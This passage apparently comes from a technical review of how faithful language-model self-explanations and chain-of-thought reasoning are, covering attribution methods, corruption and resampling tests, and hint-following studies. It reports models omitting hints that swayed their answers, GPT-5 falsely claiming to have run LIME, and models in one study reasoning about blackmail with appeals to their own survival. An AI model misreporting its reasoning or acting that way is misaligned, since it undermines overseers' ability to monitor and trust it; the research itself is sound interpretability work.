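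A recall notice usually has one or two decisive words, such as the name of a bacterium. Almost any reader would pick them, and a model that classifies the notice correctly probably relies on them. Randl and colleagues therefore think the correlation between the model's phrases and the attributions is indirect, because both match the obvious words. Phrases marked by people also scored well when the researchers masked words and checked whether the answer changed. Those people knew nothing about the models, so a model's list of phrases can pass this test even if the model has no knowledge of how it reached its answer.

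The follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), covered three tasks and models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It concludes that such extracts are the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. The guess will usually be right when the model relies on the words a person would rely on, and wrong when it relies on something unexpected, such as a user's remark, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

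Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit texts so that the models' own answers would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers asked a model to identify the key evidence first, its edits overlapped more with the words people had marked but changed its answer less often. Naming the evidence seems to have steered the models towards words that look important and away from the words they had used to reach their answers.

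*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera or a book. Each model gave an answer and scored how much each field in the records, such as title or price, mattered to it. The researchers then removed a growing share of the top-scoring fields and plotted how well the model still did. A smaller area under this curve indicates better scores, because removing the fields that mattered should hurt performance early.

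The models' own scores gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32, while two attribution methods that find important fields by altering the records stayed below 0.1. This comparison somewhat favours the attribution methods, because the test also alters records. The models' own scores were still useful for choosing which fields an attribution method should examine. This gave results that were almost as good and used a tenth to a hundredth as many tokens.

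Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their scores, and collected 20 replies from each.

- Claude consistently described a general rule. Fields on which the records differ get positive scores, fields on which they agree get negative ones, and the size depends on how much such a field usually matters.
- GPT-5 mostly claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas. It can't have done so, because LIME needs many runs on altered records. In some replies it admitted that the scores were "illustrative placeholders".
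- Llama 3.1 8B described a different method from one record to the next.

These replies are also self-reports, so they are weak evidence of where the scores came from. But anyone could apply Claude's rule to two records without knowing how Claude had compared them, which is consistent with the scores being an informed guess. *Investigating Training and Generalization* (2025) found that training can make self-explanations more faithful, so it may also improve such guesses.

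### What low agreement can mean

When a model's list and an attribution disagree, the list is sometimes wrong. Teofili and colleagues asked for scores with three differently designed prompts, and for Claude and Llama the resulting rankings of fields often had correlations between 0 and 0.5. At least some of those rankings must be poor descriptions of the model, unless the prompts also changed how it compared the records. Huang and colleagues allow for that possibility by treating one model under two prompts as two different models. They compute LIME and leave-one-out with the same prompt that produced the self-reported scores.

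The attribution may be wrong instead. Attribution methods often disagree with one another, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found, in tests on a model's internal features, that agreement between methods didn't track agreement with measured causal effects. In the entity-resolution study, the scores that models gave to whole fields often had almost no correlation with the scores they gave to the words in those fields. This is less damning than it looks, because one of the attribution methods had average correlations of only 0.15 to 0.35 on the same check.

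Removing words can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the words' meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that studies rarely measure this sensitivity separately. A tester can measure it by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as altering the punctuation, and seeing how much the answer changes.

Even if the list and the attribution are both right, the comparison can make them look inconsistent. To compare phrases with token scores, Randl and colleagues gave every token in a named phrase a score of 1 and every other token a score of almost 0. Suppose a prompt has 20 words, including the six in "I think the answer is B". The attribution gives "B" 0.62 and each of the other 19 words 0.02, so the remark as a whole has 72% of the influence. The model names the remark, which is the best answer it could give. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

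$$r = \frac{0.72 - 6 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{4.2} \times \sqrt{0.342}} \approx 0.35$$

The score is low only because the model named a phrase and the attribution method gave a high score to just one word in it. Scoring the whole phrase as a single unit would fix this. Gradient and attention methods also tend to give high scores to punctuation, which no sensible explanation would mention even though it helps a model process a sentence.

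A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by skipping the attribution and removing the words the model named. If this changes the output no more than removing random words does, the model's list contains little information about what mattered. If it changes the output more than removing random words, but no more than removing words listed by a person who saw only the input, the model may have just guessed well.

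### Matching free text to the input

Most explanations are sentences rather than lists of input words, so the tester first has to decide which parts of the prompt they refer to. "The archaeological evidence favours B" might refer to one word of the question or to all of it. "The Hohokam grew maize" may draw on what the model learned in training, in which case removing words from the prompt can't test it properly. A mistake in any of these decisions counts against the explanation.

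*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) avoids matching errors by making models choose their top three factors from a fixed list of names, although this is easier than writing an explanation unaided. It removes each factor to see whether the output changes, and keeps only that factor to see whether the output stays the same. The models' rankings partly agreed with these measurements, and the level of agreement varied by model and task. But their top three were not reliably the three strongest factors by either measure.

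The concept-level test by Matton and colleagues does accept free text, but it relies on another language model to do the matching.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extend sufficiency to free-text explanations without matching them to words in the input. They have the model write alternative inputs that fit its explanation, and measure whether the explanation contains enough information to account for the answer. For "You said B, so I went with B", the alternatives might be other questions on which a user suggests B. If the model nearly always answers B, the explanation is sufficient.

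Nguyen and colleagues prove that the result depends on which alternative inputs the tester allows. For example, a model might follow the user on hard questions about archaeology but ignore the user on simple arithmetic, so the same explanation would pass with one set of questions and fail with the other. The researchers let the model supply the alternatives because they also want to test its expectations about inputs. By this measure, explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better.

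## Do the written reasoning steps carry the answer?

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its own text becomes part of the input to the answer. A user's remark, "I think the answer is B", can then influence the answer along two routes:

```
prompt ─────────────────────────► answer
   │                                 ▲
   └─────► written reasoning ────────┘
```

The remark acts directly if the model takes B from the prompt regardless of the reasoning, and indirectly if the remark changes the reasoning and that reasoning leads to B.

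A tester can separate the routes by mixing prompts and reasoning. Let $x$ be the question without the remark and $x_h$ the question with it. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes for each, and $p$ the probability of B. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use these definitions, averaged over many questions:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

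Here is an invented example:

| Probability of B | Reasoning $c$ | Reasoning $c_h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the remark | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with the remark | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.50. The total change is 0.80, more than their sum, because the remark and the reasoning reinforce each other. The large indirect effect means the reasoning carried much of the remark's influence, even if it never mentions the remark.

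### Corrupting the reasoning

A simple way to test whether the reasoning matters is to damage it and see if the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this in four ways and illustrates them with the question of what 5! equals.

| Test | What the model reads before answering | Answer in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5! = 1x2x3x4x5. 1x2x3x4x5 = 120. | 120 |
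| Cutting the reasoning short | 5! = 1x2x3x4x5. | 50 |
| Adding a mistake | 5! = 1x2x3x4x5. 1x2x3x4x5 = 100. | 100 |
| Paraphrasing | 5! = 1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5, which is 120. | 120 |
| Filler | … … … … | 100 |

In the mistake test, another model writes an error into one sentence, and the model under test continues from there. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, the model probably didn't need the missing or damaged steps. The paraphrasing test checks whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. The filler test checks whether the model benefits just from having more tokens to compute over.

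Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. In the tests where they cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or mistake. The score is the area above this curve, so it is 0 if the answer never changes.

| Task | Score, cuts | Score, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
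|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions and less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. On logic questions, it influenced many answers but barely improved accuracy. Filler text in place of the reasoning gave no gain in accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the content of the reasoning for this model, though newer models may differ.

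An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning is unfaithful, because a capable model may accurately describe a method it could have used without writing it out. Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did, which they took as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully.

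Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison on three families of open models. A weak model may give the same letter twice because it favours that letter, so they divided the score by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score closely followed the models' accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.74 compared with 0.025 before the correction, which suggests that it largely measured which models could solve the questions.

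The answer also depends more on the written steps when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, planted a mistake in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Only the school arithmetic mistakes were numerical, so Jia and Mu also planted numerical mistakes in harder arithmetic problems, where the rate was 64.5%.

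When the answer stayed the same despite a mistake inserted into the reasoning, the model had either ignored the mistake or corrected it. A model that corrects the mistake has used the written reasoning, but a corruption test finds no influence because the answer did not change. The two cases are hard to tell apart. When Jia and Mu reworded their instructions to the language model that sorted responses into these cases, the share it classed as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%.

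*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for showing that the written text carries the answer. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, and adding text without that content should not have the same effect. The answer should also not be settled in the model's internal states before it is settled in the text. Corruption tests use only the text and answers, so they can't check this last condition.

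### Resampling the reasoning

A planted sentence may also have little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. The model's own sentences also changed the final decision much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Tests that use handwritten edits may therefore understate how much the reasoning matters.

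Deleting a sentence from the reasoning may not remove its idea, because the model can write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning until the idea did not reappear. They found that sentences appealing to the model's own survival had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail, although a reader might well take them for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

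Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance without editing the reasoning. They let the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence that questioned the setup left this rate unchanged, while a similar sentence about the coordinates of a point raised it from 52% to 94%. Language models that read the reasoning identified important steps better than chance, but performed far below the maximum the data allowed.

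A step can score zero even when the answer depends on its result. If the model would almost always have worked out the same result anyway, writing the step down doesn't change the chance of reaching the answer.

### Scoring every step with AttriCoT

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since 50 continuations at each of 300 steps is 15,000 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that needs less compute and keeps the written text fixed. It divides the prompt into $S$ units and the output into $T$ units, such as sentences, then removes one unit at a time and runs the model on the rest.

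Each run gives the probability of every later token, so removing a unit once is enough to measure its effect on all later units. The analysis takes $S + T$ runs, plus one for the original text. With 5 prompt units and 95 output units, that is 101 runs for 4,940 scores.

AttriCoT fits a linear formula to the average log-probability of the tokens in each output unit $y_t$:

$$\frac{1}{|y_t|} \log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier units}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau)$$

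Here $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if absent. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of prompt unit $x_s$ on $y_t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of an earlier output unit $y_\tau$. If every run removes a single unit and the fit has no penalty, these coefficients are leave-one-out scores, so they have the same weakness with redundant text, such as two steps that state the same result.

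To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the units before a given output unit, starting with those AttriCoT ranked highest, and measured how far the output unit's log-probability fell. A larger area under the resulting curve means a better ranking. The table compares AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that also removes one sentence at a time but measures the change in the whole distribution over tokens. "DS" marks models distilled from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model.

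| AttriCoT / Thought Anchors | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 231 / 196 | 217 / 182 | 139 / 123 | 167 / 161 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 266 / 235 | 256 / 221 | 98 / 84 | 148 / 134 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 254 / 223 | 264 / 228 | 132 / 119 | 140 / 128 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 167 / 149 | 203 / 176 | 65 / 54 | 85 / 70 |
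| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 277 / 274 | 348 / 335 | 174 / 174 | 292 / 292 |

AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, though only slightly on the logic puzzles. Removing pairs of units as well doubled the computation and improved the results a little.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models to rank the units themselves. On GSM8K, these rankings scored only 40 to 54% as high as AttriCoT's, so the models were poor at identifying which parts of their own reasoning mattered. However, the test favours AttriCoT, because the test and AttriCoT both remove text and measure the same log-probability.

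The prompt's measured influence was high at the start of the output, fell, and usually rose again between about half and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models may have been checking their answers against the question at that point.

AttriCoT needs log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies, so it can't run on services that return only text. Because it holds the other units fixed, each score covers only direct influence. To get the total influence, the tester has to combine scores along each path, as Walker and Ewetz do.

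### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

The cue test counts reasoning as unfaithful if it omits a cue that changed the answer. Anthropic, presenting the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, says such omissions matter because people want to monitor reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and because a model might hide part of its thought process.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they expect any short account of a model's computation to leave something out. In their view, the cue test measures whether a model's explanation mentions a known influence, which is useful but isn't the same as faithfulness.

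Zaman and Srivastava tested three small open models and repeated some experiments on two larger ones. They gave the models a cue that suggested an answer. The cue was a professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, or black squares that marked the right options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. When a cue changed a small model's answer, the reasoning did not mention it about 80% of the time or more. They then applied other tests to these supposedly unfaithful responses.

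In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with three dots and counted the reasoning as faithful if the model no longer gave the suggested answer. The results varied greatly.

| Responses that passed the filler test | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 61 of 158 | 76 of 160 | 58 of 95 |
| Gemma 3 4B, StrategyQA | 0 of 83 | 0 of 156 | 27 of 65 |
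| Qwen3 32B, OpenBookQA | 31 of 55 | 36 of 146 | 47 of 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBookQA | 15 of 120 | 1 of 471 | 3 of 6 |

Another test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without writing out its reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in more than half of the eligible responses, for every cue and dataset. For Gemma 3 4B on StrategyQA with the professor's opinion as the cue, forgetting a step changed the answer in none of the 83 eligible responses.

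Reasoning that omits a cue can still affect the answer, so passing these tests doesn't make it an honest account. For example, a user's remark may lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B. If replacing that argument with dots changes the answer, the response passes even though it doesn't mention the remark's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model may mention the cue if it gets more attempts. They took 128 responses per question and estimated the chance of at least one mention among $k$ responses that followed the cue:

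$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that followed the cue, and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned it. When the cue was the professor's opinion and $k = 16$, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other small models. With the other two cues, the chance hardly rose as $k$ increased.

This is weak evidence about a single response, and users normally read only one. If each response had an independent 13.4% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be $1 - 0.866^{16} \approx 0.90$. Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance mentions would make the curve rise similarly for every cue. But a cue with a 0.5% chance of being mentioned in each response would have only an 8% chance of being mentioned at least once in 16, so different rates of mention could explain the different curves.

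Their automated judge was also unreliable. In a check against 100 human labels, it found only 31% of the real mentions, and 36% of the mentions it reported were real. It wrongly reported a mention in 11% of the responses without one. If such errors were independent, they alone would produce at least one apparent mention among 16 responses about 85% of the time. The flat curves for the other cues suggest that the error rate was lower there, but the 90% figure needs to be checked with a better judge. The filler and unlearning results are more reliable, since they barely changed when the researchers kept only responses with no words from the cue.

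### Which route did the cue take?

Attribution can help determine whether an unmentioned cue affected the answer directly or indirectly, through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects in responses that didn't mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for every small model and dataset. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two.

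The metadata tag's direct effect on the answer was generally larger than its indirect effect through the written reasoning, while the opposite was generally true of the black squares. For Qwen3 32B, the reasoning written in response to the metadata tag made the suggested answer less likely, so any influence towards that answer came directly from the prompt.

They also looked for the cue in the model's internal layers with the logit lens, which converts a layer's intermediate output into a ranking of likely tokens. Even when a response never used words such as "Stanford" or "professor", these words sometimes ranked among the top five. This often happened near the word "answer", around contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. In Llama 3.2 3B, the signal peaked between layers 20 and 25. These rankings are weaker evidence than the measured effects, since the words may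 not have affected the output.

Macar and colleagues traced the indirect route sentence by sentence. They selected 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one response that followed the hint without mentioning it, and pasted growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

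An experiment by Du and colleagues is compatible with this, though it may seem to contradict it. They had Qwen3 1.7B judge whether the narrators of 100 personal anecdotes were in the wrong. At least one step clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer in 58% of responses without a cue, but in only 15% with one. The cue stayed in the prompt during resampling, so the model could have written a different biased argument each time and still reached the same verdict. The cue made the answer predictable from the start, but it could have done so either directly or through the arguments it led the model to write.

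With white-box access, gradients give a quicker estimate. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, add up the sizes $g_t$ of the gradients at the prompt tokens and divide by the total over the prompt, reasoning and answer:

$$\text{prompt share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

A high prompt share suggests the prompt influenced the answer directly. The researchers compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. As they had predicted, Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged the hint more often than a DeepSeek model, had a lower prompt share. Another measure, based on blocking the answer's access to the reasoning, ranked the two models in the opposite order. A comparison of two models can't establish that a measure works, and this one uses mentioning the hint as the standard of faithfulness, a standard that Zaman and Srivastava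 reject.

Whether an omission matters to a reader depends on what they want from the text, so even a precise measurement of the two routes can't settle it. Suppose the remark influenced the answer entirely through an argument about maize. Someone who wants to learn about the Hohokam can check that argument and may not care what prompted it, but the omission misleads someone who wanted an independent opinion.

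## When does an attribution misdescribe the model?

When an explanation and an attribution disagree, this shows that the explanation is unfaithful only if the attribution is right. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score from Shapley values or integrated gradients does not establish that the output would rise if that part of the input increased, and that a score of zero does not establish that the part makes no difference. People often read the scores in these ways.

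### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Consider a model with one numerical input $x$, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. It might compute either of these functions:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output between those two points. Since there is only one score, every complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 for both functions. But at the input, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −1. If $x$ increases from 1 to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether increasing $x$ will raise or lower the output.

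A score of zero can also mislead. The function $0.5 + |x - 0.5|$ equals 1 at both the baseline and the input, so $x$ gets a score of 0, even though the function rises as fast as $f$ near the input.

To extend this to many features, the theorem needs a second property, linearity. Suppose the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

A linear method scores each feature $j$ as if its function $f_j$ were the whole model. If the method is also complete, that score equals the change in $f_j$ between the baseline and the input. The one-variable example therefore applies to any feature in a model with many features.

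Now suppose a tester uses only the attribution to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues construct one model of each kind with the same attribution. The tester's rule must treat them alike, so it answers "lower" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is right about the rising model with probability $1-q$ and about the falling model with probability $q$. If specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case success rates on rising and falling models, then

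$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le (1 - q) + q = 1$$

Random guessing also achieves a total of 1. The same argument applies to any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as responding to a feature and ignoring it.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

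An attribution that relies on a baseline can misdescribe the model because the baseline can be far from the input. A plain gradient doesn't use a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a small enough change to the input will affect the output.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often trained models cause such errors, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For individual features, they tested how well attributions could predict whether raising or lowering the value by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

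These experiments didn't include language models, and the theorem doesn't directly cover a user's remark that is either present or absent. But a Shapley value alone doesn't determine the effect of deleting such a remark either. In the earlier examples with two cues, a Shapley value of 1 was compatible with three different effects of deleting a cue.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proposed remedy is to decide which change matters, make it, and run the model again. For the user's remark, this is the leave-one-out comparison, which takes two runs. This approach takes many more runs when the change could take many forms. In one of their examples, a tester wants to know whether altering ten pixels by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. Detecting over 90% of sensitive models without false alarms takes about 20,000 runs, even if the output can't change faster than the input. The number of runs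 grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

### Scores that barely depend on the model

An attribution can also fail because it reflects the input and almost nothing about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this on image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This destroys what the network learned, so an attribution that describes learned behaviour should change. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

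Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, produced nearly the same picture no matter how many layers were random. Its pictures looked convincing because they traced the object in the image, but they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any trained model.

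For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

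A tester could apply the same check to a prompt. If the remark "I think the answer is B" got the same high score in a network with random weights as in the trained model, the score would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned to do with suggestions.

However, passing the check doesn't make a method accurate. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise does extremely well, because two unrelated patterns of noise have almost nothing in common. They also explained why a good method's attributions might change only a little. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful attribution should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation.

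Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring parts of an image and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient methods, although guided backpropagation had done worse than them in the randomisation test. Randomisation can therefore identify a method that ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank methods that do depend on it.

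Researchers still use the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one version of its new method, SplitLRP, gave almost identical rankings before and after the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier were randomised. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that this result is a warning but not enough to reject the method, since the earlier layers kept their weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results with all the convolutional and linear layers randomised, and leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised.

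A test's result can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a test on 28 images, one method's scores before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 but a rank correlation of −0.163. Even the lists (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0), which rank three parts in opposite orders, have a cosine similarity of 0.99. CC-SHAP compares attributions by cosine similarity, so an answer and its explanation could get a high score merely because the influence on each is spread fairly evenly over the prompt.

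### Inputs unlike those in training

Perturbation methods and tests such as comprehensiveness often run a model on inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution inputs), for example a sentence with half its words masked. The usual worry is that the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing words mattered.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection incomplete, because for a given model, replacing the words did change the output. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights.

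They imagine a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose the classifier gives "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give the mask 0.50. The importance of "great" is the difference, 0.45. Another training run might produce a classifier that gives "great" the same probability but gives the mask 0.90, and the importance would then be 0.05.

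Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models. They used each method to remove the same 20, 50 or 80% of tokens, then measured the models' accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they replaced tokens with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. Setting the embeddings to zero, a common baseline for integrated gradients, resulted in accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than using the mask token. Averaging over another model's guesses for the missing words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

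Training the classifiers on damaged text worked better. For every training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but with 50 to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points.

This training also changed the scores that explanations received. On pairs of sentences, a random search found small sets of words that made an ordinary classifier 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. When the classifier had been trained on damaged text, the best sets made it 15.4 points less confident than the full text did. On another dataset, the search's comprehensiveness score fell by 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1 with inputs it hasn't learned to handle. A good score may therefore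 reflect how easily unfamiliar inputs sway the model more than how good the explanation is.

Deleting a whole remark from a prompt can reduce the problem of unfamiliar input, because it leaves much more familiar text than masking scattered words does. For example, a prompt without the remark "I think the answer is B" is an ordinary exam question, which is familiar to a language model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose building masking into a language model's main training. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to restore text in which mask tokens replace a random share of the words. The model thus learns that a mask means missing information, and the team uses the mask as the baseline for integrated gradients. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance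 of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token occur in training, although the team describes the whole path as a series of states that the model saw then. Each position in training holds either a mask or a real token, whereas integrated gradients also use blends of the two. The team's first definition of input attribution avoids the blends by replacing a token outright with the mask. The objection based on the theorem still applies when the model has been trained with masks, because integrated gradients remain complete and linear. The proposal also doesn't help a tester who has to examine a model that someone else trained without masking.

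### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, 21 of whom had often seen such disagreements. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on a small network that sorted news sentences by topic.

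The comparison used the 11 highest-scoring words from each method, about a quarter of an average sentence. Feature agreement is the share of these words that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that both methods also put in the same position. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1.

Rank agreement is a strict measure because it counts only the words that both methods put in the same position. Suppose one method ranks four words as "B, maize, squash, Hohokam" and another as "maize, squash, Hohokam, B". Their feature agreement is 1, but their rank agreement is 0. Other measures showed more agreement on the news sentences. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, and LIME's rankings had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 with those of other methods. The methods partly agreed, but they differed enough to change which words a tester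 would expect an explanation to mention.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. This suggests that methods agree more when they score larger regions, though the two comparisons also used different methods.

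Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting attributions and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. As in the two-cue example, methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that attribution methods agree about them more often, but methods that agree could still share an error.

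Attributions can also differ because the models differ. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that retraining with a different random seed made feature rankings unstable on 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that when equally accurate models rely on different features, no single ranking of all the features can be faithful to all of those models. An attribution from an open model is therefore uncertain evidence about a closed one, even if the two perform equally well.

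### Planting a known answer

To find out which method is right, researchers can create a model whose reasons are partly known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does this for text classifiers by planting a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one label. After training, the researchers confirm that the classifier uses the shortcut, then check whether each attribution method ranks the planted word among the most important.

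Sarpong and Commey note that attribution methods that score well on other tests often miss the words that people mark as evidence. The method may be wrong, or the model may have used different words, and a planted shortcut removes much of that ambiguity.

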